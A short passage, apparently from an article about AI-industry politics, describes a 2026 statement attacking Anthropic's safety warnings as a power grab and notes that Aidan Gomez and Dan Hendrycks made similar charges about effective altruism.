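Verdon had not necessarily come to fear misaligned AI. The signatories say that Anthropic gives such warnings, and someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense can still object to a company that profits from them. The statement ends by rejecting Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", a charge familiar to critics of effective altruism. Aidan Gomez had said something very similar about effective altruists on the day Altman got his job back. Dan Hendrycks, who had faced the charge for years, was among those repeating it in 2026.
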